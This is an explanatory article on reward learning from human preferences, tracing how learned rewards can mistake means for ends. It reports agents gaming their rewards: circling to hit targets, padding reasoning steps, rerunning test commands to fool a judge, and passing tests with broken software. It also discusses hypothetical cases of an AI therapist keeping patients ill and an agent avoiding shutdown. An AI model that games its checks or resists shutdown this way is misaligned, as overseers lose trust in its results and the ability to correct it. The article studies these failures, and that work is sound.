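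Knox and colleagues conclude that mistaking advantage for reward isn't ruinous on average, but they warn that it often makes an agent seek or avoid finishing a task for no good reason. Marklund and colleagues emphasise that, in the same experiments, an agent rewarded with approximate advantages does poorly in a set of tasks that end.

The errors are partly fixable. When Knox and colleagues shifted the estimates so that the best action in each state scored 0, the two agents performed identically in all 90 worlds. The researchers don't recommend this in practice, because it could change the best policies if people had been judging the rewards in the clips. They prefer to add clips that continue after a task has ended, with no further reward, which moves the highest estimates towards 0 but not all the way.

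Marklund and Van Roy object that even exact advantages are only as good as the person's beliefs. In their grid example, the person wrongly thinks the grid wraps around, so a robot that acts on that person's advantages walks into the dead end.

### One answer at a time

Knox and colleagues used this theory to explain why training on human preferences works so well for language models, including ChatGPT and Llama 2. A conversation can have many turns, but the training treated each answer as a complete task with one score, which is equivalent to a discount factor of 0.

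They found this choice odd if the score is a reward, because rewards are supposed to add up over a whole task. The developers did not explain the choice. If the score is an advantage, the choice needs no explanation, because the best answer is the one with the highest score, whatever the discount factor.

This also protects a model whose scores are pure value. Suppose an agent uses the value function from the worked case as its reward but looks only at the next state. From the common state, it chooses the means (979) over staying (0). From the means, it chooses the end (990) over staying (979). It makes the right choice each time, although the same reward would make a patient agent stay at the means forever. The scores already reflect the person's looking ahead when she made her choices, and the agent never counts the same score twice.

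The model produces its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and developers often train it as if each token were a step. But it receives no reward until the answer is complete, so it can't gain reward by lingering partway through.

A model trained like this can look no further ahead than the people who score it. It may also favour the current turn over the whole conversation, which *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes as a known problem. Developers therefore have good reasons to train over longer stretches. But Knox and colleagues point out that when each clip is a single step, the standard method learns the same reward whatever discount factor one has in mind. A developer who later uses the reward model to train a more patient agent will therefore get no warning from it.

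### Does agent training remove the protection?

Language models now learn to carry out long tasks, such as writing software or doing research on the web, by reinforcement learning. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes training on preferences as a one-step problem. An agent acts over many steps and maximises the discounted sum of its rewards, which can include a reward for completing the task and smaller ones for progress. Unlike a model that writes a single answer, it can repeat an action, and the rewards determine whether doing so increases that sum.

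A slight mixture of ends and means often does little harm because the agent is rewarded only at the end, so it gains nothing by lingering just short of completing the task. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, describes the reward in agent training as sparse and terminal, and *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) uses a single reward for completing the task. The agent may still pursue the wrong thing. If it is rewarded for passing a set of tests that people wanted only as a means to working software, it may pass them with software that doesn't work.

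A single reward at the end becomes harder to learn from as tasks get longer, since the agent can't easily tell which of its many actions helped. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes how researchers have responded by adding signals for the steps in between. Some of these signals are estimates of advantage, which are safer in principle. Others are rewards for the steps themselves, and models have learned to exploit some of them:

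- In *ScalePRM* (2025), 40 per cent of the reward was the average rating of a solution's steps. Models broke simple operations into needless small steps to raise the share that were correct. Taking an average instead of a sum didn't prevent this.
- In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025), a rating model scored every turn of a system in which several models work together. Training collapsed after only 30 steps, which the researchers attribute to exploitation of the ratings.

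Designers have started to build in limits. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) gives an agent 0.1 for each valid use of a tool, such as a search engine, but caps the total at 1 to discourage pointless calls. Success earns 1 and failure costs 1. An agent that fails after ten valid calls therefore gets 0 from the two rewards combined, while one that succeeds without any calls gets 1. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), another survey, lists Clip and Delta among the known corrections for repetitive or overlong reasoning.

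Multi-turn training on learned preferences comes closest to what Knox and colleagues had in mind. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* reports one such experiment, which moved from scoring single replies to training over whole conversations with a simulated user. The reward model's score kept rising, while performance on MindEval, a separate benchmark, first improved and then fell. But this had also happened with single replies, and the model had some of the same bad habits in both settings, such as asking several questions at once. Training on single replies therefore doesn't prevent every kind of exploitation, and the experiment doesn't show that training over whole conversations turned means into ends.

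The protection is therefore weaker for agents than for chatbots. It mostly survives where a reward comes once, at the end, but it depends on careful design where there are rewards for steps. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes how an agent that earns reward for repeatedly fixing its work and trying again can fool the judge by rerunning the same test command several times. The remedy is a second score for each use of a tool, −1 for a listed bad habit and 0 otherwise. Like an exact advantage, this score is never positive, so the agent can't gain from it by repeating steps. However, it penalises only the listed habits, whereas an exact advantage would penalise every wrong step.

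## Where has this failure been seen?

Researchers have seen agents pursue a means as if it were the end, both in a bicycle simulator and in several computer games. They have seen the same failure, less clearly, in language models learning to solve maths problems. None of these systems was in public use. In most cases, the agents hadn't learned the failure from human choices, because a person had written the reward by hand or a computer program had made the choices.

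### Rewards written by hand

Researchers have long known that rewarding an agent for steps towards its goal is risky. Marklund and colleagues quote a warning from Sutton and Barto's 1998 textbook that an agent rewarded for subgoals might find a way to achieve them "without achieving the real goal".

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, tried to train an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. The circles were around the starting point, according to the original passage as reproduced by Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2021) in *Policy invariant explicit shaping*, although Marklund and colleagues describe the agent as circling the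 goal.

Each lap of a circle with a 50-metre radius takes the bicycle 100 metres closer to a distant goal and then 100 metres back. The agent earned reward during the first half of every lap and lost none during the second.

The shaping theorem that Ng and colleagues published a year later shows how to add the missing loss, and Klassen introduces it with the circling bicycle. But the theorem requires a potential for each state, and designers can't always express their advice that way. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method that learns the potentials from any advice, such as a point for every step right or down on the way to the bottom right corner of a grid. They claimed that it left the best policies unchanged, but Behboudian and colleagues showed that it could change them and that a corrected version no longer made learning faster. Behboudian and colleagues' own method keeps the advice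 out of the reward. The advice instead influences which actions the agent tries early in training, and this influence fades to zero.

The best-known case is in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people playing it would try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course, and OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect how well players raced. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average the agent scored 20 per cent more than human players.

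The boat case has both properties that Marklund and colleagues say cause severe misalignment. The targets keep coming back, while a player can finish a race only once, and circling in a lagoon does nothing to win the race. But the case doesn't show what can happen when a reward mixes means with ends only slightly, since this score rewarded little except the means.

DeepMind (2020) presents the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it wasn't potential-based. This describes the effect well, although the points were part of the game and OpenAI hadn't added them as hints. OpenAI's post reports no fix, but it suggests that the agent could learn from human demonstrations, since nearly everyone would try to finish the race, and that even very little human feedback might have stopped the circling.

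### Rewards learned from comparisons

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents to play nine Atari games without showing them the score. Each agent first imitated recordings of an expert player. A reward model then learned from comparisons between 25-step clips (about 1.7 seconds), and the agent tried to maximize the predicted reward. The longest experiments used 6,800 comparisons over 50 million steps of play. In most experiments, a program compared the clips using the game's true reward, which was cheaper than paying people and made the results easier to check.

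The reward model and the agent normally learned together, so new comparisons covered whatever the agent had recently started doing. To test the reward models, Ibarz and colleagues froze finished ones from successful runs and used them to train new agents. In three games, the new agents did much worse than agents whose reward model had kept learning. The new agents' predicted reward rose sharply while their game score fell. The table gives the scores in those three games when the reward model kept learning.

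| Game | Expert's recordings, average | Agent trained on the true score | Agent trained on a reward model that kept learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 71,023 | 106,000 | 35,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 4,640 | 3,000 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 42,500 | 52,000 |

Marklund and colleagues describe what went wrong in two of the games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb a ladder to get a key that it needs to complete the level. It climbed to the top rung and stayed there. A video of the run shows a high predicted reward while the agent moves up the ladder. In Private Eye, a suspect hides in a window, and the agent should jump up and catch him. Instead it paced left and right below the window, collecting predicted reward but no points.

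The Private Eye agent sometimes did jump, but missed. Marklund and colleagues take this as a sign that the reward model also rewarded almost catching the suspect, which they call a separate phenomenon. A near miss looks much like a catch, so the model may have confused the two. In that case, it failed to recognise the end, whereas when the agent paced, it rewarded a means.

The frozen reward models almost certainly learned from the program's comparisons of clips, not from people's. Each model came from the best of several runs, and Ibarz and colleagues had only one run per game with human judges. The program judges clips by their true reward and doesn't look ahead, so the failure probably didn't arise because the reward models learned to reward what people hoped would come next.

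Ibarz and colleagues point instead to timing. Each comparison is between whole clips, so it doesn't show which moment earned the reward. Suppose the key is worth 1 point and the agent always spends five steps at the top of the ladder before taking it. A reward model that gives 0.2 points for each of those steps and nothing for the key predicts the right total for every clip that shows the whole sequence. Only clips that start or stop partway through could reveal the mistake. An agent that stays at the top of the ladder then collects 5 points in 25 steps, when the key was worth only 1.

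The expert recordings may have made this worse. In some experiments, the system automatically marked clips from the recordings as better than clips from the agent's first games, when the agent had only learned by imitating the expert. That would tend to reward whatever the expert did more often than the agent on the way to the key, perhaps including climbing the ladder.

So the ladder supports only part of the theory. It shows that a learned reward can credit a means and that an agent will then stay there, but not that human foresight put the reward in the wrong place. It meets the two properties reasonably well. In training, a new game followed each old one and the agent got no signal that anything had ended, so it could return to the key slowly, although Marklund and colleagues say it can never return to the goal because the game ends when it completes the level. A slow return still makes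 staying on the ladder the better choice. The agent also didn't have to be very patient. Its discount factor was 0.99, so it looked roughly 100 steps ahead, which is less than seven seconds of play.

The experiments with human judges got less attention, but they are better evidence about people's choices. Ibarz and colleagues told the judges, who were contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning, to consider only the outcome visible in each clip. The judges seem to have looked ahead anyway, since they preferred clips in which the agent appeared to be exploring in a particular direction. Their preferences created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour instead of encouraging it to explore.

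In Pong and Breakout, the judges cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. The agent sometimes dropped the ball because the restart gave it an easy hit. Hitting the ball is a means to scoring, and dropping it loses a point in Pong and a life in Breakout. This is probably the clearest observed case of a system that learned a means from people's choices and then pursued it at the expense of the end. In Montezuma's Revenge, the judges marked down clips in which the agent died, although dying doesn't lower the score, and the agent became passive.

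The evidence is still thin. With one run per game, chance could explain some of the differences. The judges also made mistakes in 5 to 10 per cent of their comparisons, and random mistakes at that rate hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. In most games the agents did about as well with human judges as with the program. In Beamrider they did better, probably because the judges rewarded useful steps along the way.

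Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when they froze the reward model, and concluded that continued feedback is an effective repair. That makes sense when a program gives the feedback. Once the agent starts sitting on the ladder, the program receives clips in which nothing is scored and rates them accordingly. But a person who looks ahead may keep preferring the top of the ladder to the bottom, because the key is closer. The agents also fell into the reward pits even though people were labelling new clips about every six hours.

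### Step rewards for language models

In language models, the closest parallel to the circling boat is a model that writes empty steps to collect good ratings. Gao and colleagues saw this in experiments where a model padded its solutions with single words and emoji. They used only models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which are small by current standards, and noted that larger ones still needed testing.

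Step ratings can also make solutions too short. *Stop Summation* describes models that stopped reasoning and wrote meaningless text instead. The rating model reads a solution from left to right, so its high rating of this text couldn't reflect the fact that nothing followed. This resembles mistaking value for reward, because an opening deserves a high rating only if a solution comes after it. In one run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers doubled the step rewards. Training collapsed at step 365, and both reward and accuracy fell sharply.

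Other failures look similar but have different causes. *Stop Summation* also reports models that put everything into one enormous step, because the formula that compared each answer with the others penalised answers with more steps. That error had little to do with means and ends. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), models trained on step ratings alone reached nearly perfect ratings while their accuracy stagnated. The paper attributes 43 per cent of the gain in ratings to style. The rating model had rewarded fluent writing as if it were correct reasoning, much as the Atari reward model seems to have rewarded a near miss as if it were a catch.

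Rewarding a means doesn't always lead to padding. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a reward of 3 points for writing at least three lines of reasoning, whether or not the answer was right. Padding would probably have made wrong answers at least as long as right ones, but on 1,319 school maths problems the model averaged 6.5 lines when it was right and 5.5 when it was wrong. Lines with arithmetic were also more common in right answers, at 63 per cent against 51 per cent. The researchers say this doesn't rule out subtler tricks. The reward also gave the model little incentive to pad, since a fourth line earned nothing more.

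### Milestone rewards for agents

Designers now often reward AI agents for reaching milestones in long tasks. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) applies this approach to agents that operate mobile apps. A language model turns a successful run into a list of milestones, which then guide further training. Most of these milestones are means, because the user cares about the result, not each screen along the way.

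Two designs stop agents from earning the reward for the same milestone twice. *ERA* (2025) trains agents on physical tasks that typically take about 20 steps, and rewards each subgoal only the first time the agent reaches it. *Can Jev be Your Q or Policy in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) does the same, but still lets the agent choose a completed milestone again when it needs to, for instance after dropping a key. With five milestones worth 0.1 each, an agent can earn at most 0.5 from them, however long it stays, though it may still make a detour to reach a milestone that doesn't help. In the second paper, milestone guidance brought no improvement in the main tests.

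Agents get stuck partway through tasks, but not necessarily because of their rewards. *HIPIF* (2026) describes a common failure in which an agent working on a subgoal repeats the same action and gets the same observation. It treats this as poor execution and uses extra rewards to correct it. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), an agent at first used up all its time on the first two subgoals, but with more training it learned to move on and complete the later ones. If rewards for subgoals had been holding it there, more training should have made it stay longer.

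There seems to be no well-documented case yet of a language-model agent repeating a milestone to keep collecting its reward. *Lean4AgenticRL* describes a close case, in which an agent reran the same test command to impress a judge. The lack of cases may partly reflect good design, since researchers who know about the boat race take care to reward each milestone only once.

### When the reward is right

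An agent can also learn to pursue a means even when its reward is correct. Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in mazes with keys and chests. It earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Keys were scarce and chests plentiful during training. When this was reversed in the test mazes, the agent kept collecting keys well beyond the number it could use.

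In a training maze with three keys and ten chests, every key opens a chest. An agent that pursues keys for their own sake therefore does as well as one that pursues them to open chests, provided it also opens a chest when it has a key. In a test maze with ten keys and three chests, seven keys are useless, but the first agent still spends its time picking them up, while the second ignores them.

This is the same ambiguity an assistant faces when it watches Alice choose vegetables, but it arises at a different point. Alice's assistant has to infer a reward function from behaviour that several reward functions could explain. In the maze, the reward function is correct, but training has to produce one policy when several would earn the same rewards. Researchers call the result *goal misgeneralisation* because the agent stays competent in new surroundings but pursues the wrong goal.

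The two kinds of failure need different repairs. Rewarding the boat for finishing the race would have stopped it from circling. A better reward function wouldn't have helped in the maze, because the agent was already rewarded only for opening chests. Training it in some mazes with more keys than chests might have helped, since hoarding keys there takes time that the agent could spend on chests. The two properties of Marklund and colleagues don't predict when the maze failure will happen either. They concern an agent that has found the best policy for a wrong reward, whereas the maze agent had the right reward but learned a suboptimal policy.

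The keys example still matters for reward learning. Even if a future method separated ends from means perfectly and produced exactly Alice's reward function, an agent trained on that function could come to treat a means as an end when the two had always gone together in training.

### Two imagined cases

Marklund and colleagues add two hypothetical cases of what the failure might look like outside games. The first is an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder, who may wash their hands or check their locks over and over. Human therapists often expose a patient to a thought that triggers the compulsion and ask her to resist it, at first for perhaps a minute and later for longer. A reward model that learns from choices between transcripts of such sessions is likely to reward the short abstentions for their own sake. The AI therapist may then ask for a minute's abstention at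 every session and never for longer, because the reward stops once a cured patient leaves.

How well this fits the two properties depends on what happens after a cure. Suppose each session with an abstention earns the system 1 point, a cure takes 20 sessions, and the cure itself earns another 10 points. If a new patient arrives straight after each cure, the system earns 30 points in 20 sessions by curing people, or 1.5 per session, compared with 1 per session by stalling. If the next patient takes longer than the time of ten sessions to arrive, or never comes, stalling earns more. The system would therefore be safer in a busy clinic than in an app that one patient uses on her own.

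The example also applies only to a system that counts rewards over many sessions. A system trained to write the best single reply can't gain reward by keeping a patient ill. And somebody would probably notice that patients weren't getting better. Marklund and colleagues accept that a well-meaning provider would fix the problem, but expect the system might then pursue another means that would need its own fix.

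The usual worry about shutdown is that an agent will resist it because staying on is a means to almost any goal. In their second case, Marklund and colleagues describe another way this could happen. If a person wants an agent to shut down, and the agent's reward function gives some credit for steps towards shutdown, the agent may stay on so that it can keep taking those steps.

Shutdown fits the first property very well if the agent earns nothing once it is off, because it can shut down only once. But if the designer rewards every moment spent off, and the agent takes those later rewards into account, then the end can keep earning reward for ever and the first property no longer holds. The second property requires steps that the agent can repeat, or a state just short of shutdown in which it can wait. Closing a program, for example, earns reward repeatedly only if the agent can reopen it.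 The example shows that the mechanism is possible, but it depends on more special assumptions than the therapist example does.

### Deployed systems

No one appears to have shown a deployed system failing in this way. Marklund and colleagues draw their examples of learned rewards in realistic settings from the Atari experiments and their two hypothetical cases. They leave the question of how the failure shows up in real environments to future work.

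This failure would be hard to demonstrate in an AI assistant. The Atari researchers could compare the predicted reward with the game score, but nobody has such a score for what a person really wants from an assistant. Suppose a language-learning app kept giving a student exercises that were too easy. Its reward model might have learned to reward finished exercises for their own sake, or its developers might have rewarded them on purpose to keep people using the app. An outsider who saw only the exercises couldn't tell which. They would also need the reward model, the choices it learned from, and an independent measure of whether the student was learning the language.

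## Can a better model of human choice separate ends from means?

Standard reward learning treats means as ends because it uses a single reward function to explain everything that influences a person's choices. Marklund and Van Roy's learner fits a reward function and a value function together, so the reward function can capture what a person wants and the value function can capture what she expects. They prove that, under two axioms, this method recovers her ends even if her expectations are wrong. How much it helps in practice depends on whether people choose the way the model assumes.

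### Two functions instead of one

The learner assumes that people choose by bootstrapped return, which is the reward within a segment plus the value of its last state. It then looks for the reward function and value function that together make the recorded choices most likely. In a small environment, these can be two tables, one listing a reward for each state and action, the other a value for each state. In a large environment, a neural network can produce both. The learner estimates people's expectations from the same choices, so it doesn't need their beliefs as a separate input.

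This can work because a state's reward counts toward the score when a clip passes through it, while its value counts only when the clip ends there. The made-up states X and N have the same reward but different values. The standard learner rated X above N because it had only one number to explain both choices between clips that passed through these states and choices between clips that ended in them. A learner with separate reward and value functions can set the difference in reward to 0 and the difference in value to 2, which predicts both kinds of choice exactly.

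The method therefore needs clips that pass through states as well as clips that stop in them. A person who compares two answers to the same prompt scores each one by the reward for giving it plus the value of the resulting state of the conversation. Her choices depend only on the sum, so a learner could treat all of it as reward or all of it as value and predict them equally well. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues similarly observe in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) that the differences between choice models effectively disappear when each decision is a single step, as it is in most training of language models on human preferences. A better formula won't separate ends from means in that training unless people also compare longer conversations.

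### Two axioms and a theorem

The first axiom is that a reward function captures how the person would choose among complete futures, which may run forever and depend on chance. She prefers the future with the higher average reward or, if the averages are equal, the one that does better along the way.

The second axiom links short segments to complete futures. When she compares two segments, she imagines how each will continue and prefers the one whose imagined future she likes better. Her picture of how the agent will behave and how the world works may be quite wrong. But she must use the same picture for every segment, and the share of time she expects the agent to spend in each state in the long run can't depend on how the segment ended.

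Marklund and Van Roy prove in their *Alignment Theorem* that if both axioms hold, some pair of reward and value functions matches her preferences between segments. They also prove that in any matching pair, the reward function ranks complete futures exactly as she does, so the learner can use any pair that fits.

To see why, let $\bar r$ be the average reward per step in the future she imagines. By the second axiom, this average is the same after every segment. She can then score a segment by

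$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(r(s_t,a_t)-\bar r\big) + V(s_T)$$

where $V(s_T)$ is the total of $r-\bar r$ that she expects after the segment ends. The learned reward is $r-\bar r$. Her beliefs affect $\bar r$, but this subtracts the same number from the reward of every state and action, which never changes which policy is best. The rest of her beliefs go into $V$, which the agent can ignore.

Suppose she wants a robot to go to one corner of a 25-square grid and stay there, so her reward is 1 per step in the corner and 0 elsewhere. If she expects the robot to get there eventually, $\bar r$ is 1, and the learned reward is 0 in the corner and −1 elsewhere. If she expects it to wander forever and spend equal time on every square, $\bar r$ is 0.04, and the learned reward is 0.96 in the corner and −0.04 elsewhere. In both cases, the learned reward is 1 higher in the corner than on any other square.

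The condition about passing effects allows for permanent outcomes as long as she expects the same one after every segment, as with the robot that always ends up in the corner. But if she thinks the robot breaks for good in one clip and not in another, the two imagined futures have different averages, no single constant covers both, and the theorem doesn't apply. Irreversible steps also make it impossible to use how quickly the agent can get from state to state to limit the harm from a slight mixture, so the theorem doesn't cover some of the tasks where it would be most useful.

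The axioms are normative assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann said a learner would need, so none of this contradicts their proof that behaviour alone can't reveal what people want. Marklund and Van Roy also assume that a person picks the segment she prefers more than half the time, which rules out someone who reliably picks what she wants least. They add that comparing segments may require weaker assumptions than inverse reinforcement learning does, because segments show how things turned out as well as what the agent did.

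### Two simulated people with one goal

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on a five-by-five grid, with two simulated people who both want the robot to reach the top right corner and stay there. Both expect it to make progress on nine steps out of ten and otherwise to stay put. One knows that the walls are solid, so the bottom left corner is eight steps from the goal. The other thinks that a robot can leave through one wall and come back in through the opposite one, which would put that corner only two steps away. If the goal has a value of 0, the bottom left corner has a value of −8.9 for the first person and −2.2 for the second.

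A program simulated each person's choices between pairs of segments, using the formula for bootstrapped return. Each segment was three states long, with the robot starting on a random square and moving at random. To make learning harder, the researchers left out pairs that ended in the same state. They rescaled the learned rewards to run from 0 to 1 and calculated the root-mean-square error, an average that gives more weight to large errors. The error fell to 0.1 after about 15,000 comparisons, and the learner recovered the same reward function from both people, even though their beliefs differed.

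Fifteen thousand comparisons is a lot for 25 squares. At the speed of the contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues, making them would take 12 to 21 hours.

Learning became much slower when the researchers multiplied the first person's values by 2, 4 and then 8. The logistic function helps explain why. The learner gets the most information about rewards from choices that could have gone either way. If two segments differ by 1 in score, the person picks the better one 73 per cent of the time, and a small change in reward would noticeably change that rate. If they differ by 8, she picks the better one 99.97 per cent of the time, whatever the small rewards are. By the usual statistical measure, the second comparison provides nearly 600 times less information about reward than the first.

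The remedy is to compare segments that end in the same state. Both scores then include the same end-state value, which cancels out and leaves only the rewards within the segments, as Knox and colleagues had already noticed. Comparing such segments made learning faster in the simulation, and it helped most when the values were large. It would also make the standard method work, since people would make the same choices between these segments whether they chose by bootstrapped return or by partial return.

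Such pairs are easy to find on a grid, but two chess games seldom reach the same position after the opening, and two conversations hardly ever reach the same point. For the value to cancel, people must also give no weight to where a clip starts. In Knox and colleagues' van experiment, people gave the starting place about half as much weight as the rewards they saw. If two clips start in different places, roughly half the difference in value between those places would remain in the comparison.

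### When people choose by a different rule

Marklund and Van Roy also asked what happens when the learner assumes one rule of choice and the person follows another. The table shows whether the learned reward matches the person's ends if the learner has unlimited data. They assume that any learner that needs to know how the world really works does know this.

| How the person chooses | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
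|---|---|---|---|
| By partial return | yes | no | yes |
| By advantage, with correct beliefs | yes | yes | yes |
| By advantage, with wrong beliefs | no | no | no |
| By bootstrapped return | no | no | yes |

The last column has the most successes because partial return is a special case of bootstrapped return in which every state has a value of 0. Strictly, a person who ignores the future breaks the second axiom. Marklund and Van Roy fix this by adding an imaginary state with no reward, in which the world stops as soon as the clip ends.

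A learner that assumes preferences reflect advantage can fail even when a person simply compares immediate rewards. The paper's example has two states, good and bad. In the good state, staying gives a slightly negative reward and moving to the bad state gives zero. Every step in the bad state gives a reward of −1. A person who judges single steps by their immediate reward prefers moving. The learner takes her preference to mean that moving is best in the long run, so its agent goes to the bad state.

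The successes in the second row are weaker than the others. A learner that assumes partial or bootstrapped return learns the advantage as its reward. This reward ranks policies correctly in the world the person had in mind but may not in another, as the corridor with the moved door showed.

All three learners fail when a person judges actions by their advantage and has false beliefs about what the actions do. In the row of squares with a treasure at the right-hand end, a person who thinks the row wraps around regards a step left from the first square as the best possible move, with an advantage of 0. A learner that assumes partial return treats this 0 as reward and gives most steps to the right less, so its robot can push against the left wall forever without losing any reward. A learner that assumes bootstrapped return does the same, because a value of 0 everywhere explains her choices and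 her mistake becomes part of the reward it infers for each step. The learner that assumes advantage puts a large reward at the left end, as in the earlier grid example.

So it matters a good deal which row describes real people. The participants in the van experiment fell between the last row and the two rows about advantage, because they subtracted about half of the first state's value rather than all or none of it.

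This in-between position turns out to be fairly safe, at least where each action has only one possible outcome and the learner scores both states and actions. If a person subtracts a share $w$ of the first state's value, a learner that assumes bootstrapped return can still fit her choices perfectly with

$$\hat r(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + w\,\big(V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)\big), \qquad \hat V(s) = (1-w)\,V(s)$$

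Over a segment, the additions to the reward sum to $w\,V(s_T) - w\,V(s_0)$. The first term makes up for what is missing from $\hat V$, and the second is the amount she subtracts. The learner has mistaken some of her expectations for reward, but this only adds a bonus for progress. By the shaping theorem, the bonus does no harm even if her values are wrong, as long as actions have the same effects as they did in the clips.

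The complete failure in the table therefore happens only if a person scores a step by where she believes it leads, even when the clip shows it leading somewhere else. Someone who watched the robot bump into the wall might correct her belief about the wall. The danger is greater when the clips don't show the mistake, for instance because its consequences come much later.

### How much error would the three-state example tolerate?

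The grid was an easy test. Its end is a corner square where the robot can stay forever. Because that end is easy to revisit, the example lacks the first of the two properties that make mixing means with ends disastrous. Both simulated people give the corner the highest value, so a robot that treated their values as rewards would also have gone there and stayed. The simulation shows that the method can recover a reward function, but on this grid the standard method's mistake would have done no harm.

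In the worked version of the three-state example, a root-mean-square error of 0.1 could be disastrous. If the whole error fell on the means, that state's reward would be overestimated by about 17 per cent of the range from the worst reward to the best. An error there of about 1 per cent is enough to make the agent stay at the means. To rule this out, the root-mean-square error would have to be below about 0.006.

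Random errors of this kind aren't conflation as Marklund and colleagues define it, because nothing makes them proportional to value. But an agent stays at an overrated means regardless of what caused the error.

Well-chosen comparisons can make the accidental kind very small. Suppose the owner of the fishing robot sees two clips that both end with the fish landed. In the first, the robot keeps the fish on the line for an extra step, and in the second, it spends that step waiting for a bite. The values cancel and the rewards differ by 1, so she picks the second clip 73 per cent of the time. A hundred such choices would usually be enough to estimate the difference to within half a point. The agent behaves perfectly unless the means is overrated by more than 10.9 points. If her choices were much less sensitive to these rewards, she would have to make thousands of comparisons.

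No amount of data removes an error in the model of choice itself. Suppose the owner also gives each state that a clip passes through a little credit for its promise, equal to 2 per cent of its value. She might do so because a hooked fish looks like good news at every moment it is on the screen. Her score for a segment is then

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(r(s_t)+0.02\,V(s_t)\big)+V(s_T)$$

and the learner will take everything inside the sum as reward. This is exactly a conflated reward function, with a degree of conflation of just under 2 per cent. The means gets a reward of 18.6, and the agent stays there as soon as it gets more than 10.1. Comparing clips that end in the same state doesn't help, because the extra credit comes from the states in the middle.

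It is an open question whether people do this. Knox and colleagues fitted a flexible model to the van choices, but it left out the values of the states in the middle of a clip, so it couldn't have detected the habit.

### Learners with a slightly wrong model of people

Researchers had worried about small errors in the model of the person well before anyone proposed bootstrapped return. *Model mis-specification and inverse reinforcement learning*, a 2017 post by Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans, is about this problem. Most of the work since then concerns learning from behaviour, but its results are also relevant to learning from comparisons.

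Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact test of which errors in a model of human behavior are harmless. A learner with unlimited data and a wrong model will still find a reward equivalent to the person's own if, and only if, the person behaves exactly as the model predicts for someone with an equivalent reward. They count two rewards as equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order, and prove that this happens only when the rewards differ by shaping, rescaling, or S′-redistribution, which moves reward between an action's possible results.

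A person who makes fewer random slips than the learner assumes passes the test. She behaves just like somebody who slips at the assumed rate but cares twice as much about everything, and doubling every reward changes no decisions. A person with a false map can fail the test, because she looks like somebody who wants to be in a different place. The test separates harmless errors from harmful ones, but it doesn't measure how much harm a small error does.

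*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies how errors in a model of human behaviour affect the reward a learner infers, and reports one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging result applies to tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any data set and any model of the person, the paper constructs a hypothetical person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes in every situation, but whose true reward differs from the inferred one by a squared error more than half the largest possible.

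The construction makes this person behave unusually only at the exact actions in the data set. For example, if she pressed the pedal to 0.5137, she was far more likely to choose that value than 0.5138. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that such a person is unlikely in practice.

The encouraging result excludes people like that by assuming that behaviour responds smoothly to reward. Roughly, if making something more rewarding has made an action less likely, making it more rewarding still won't make the action likely again. Under this assumption,

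$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\big\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,D$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the set of numbers that describe the true reward, and $\tilde\theta$ is the learner's estimate of them. $D$ measures how far the model's predictions are from the person's real behaviour, averaged over the situations she gets into, and $c$ is larger when behaviour responds more strongly to reward. A better model of people therefore lowers the limit on the error, but because the bound applies to the squared error, halving $D$ lowers that limit by only about 30 per cent.

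Hong and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the $D$ that false beliefs about the world can produce. The limit is the error in those beliefs multiplied by $2|A|R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward and $\gamma$ the person's discount factor. With four actions and rewards of at most 1, the multiplier is 800 for somebody who looks about ten steps ahead and 80,000 for somebody who looks about a hundred steps ahead. The guarantee is therefore weakest for people who plan far ahead, who also have the most use for means.

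Their experiments gave better results than the bounds guarantee. They simulated people who overestimate their control over events, short-sighted people and people still learning the task. They also recorded ten real people landing a simulated spacecraft, who tended to crash because they didn't allow properly for gravity. As the model came closer to how these people flew, the inferred reward steadily improved, and a small error in the model never produced a badly wrong one.

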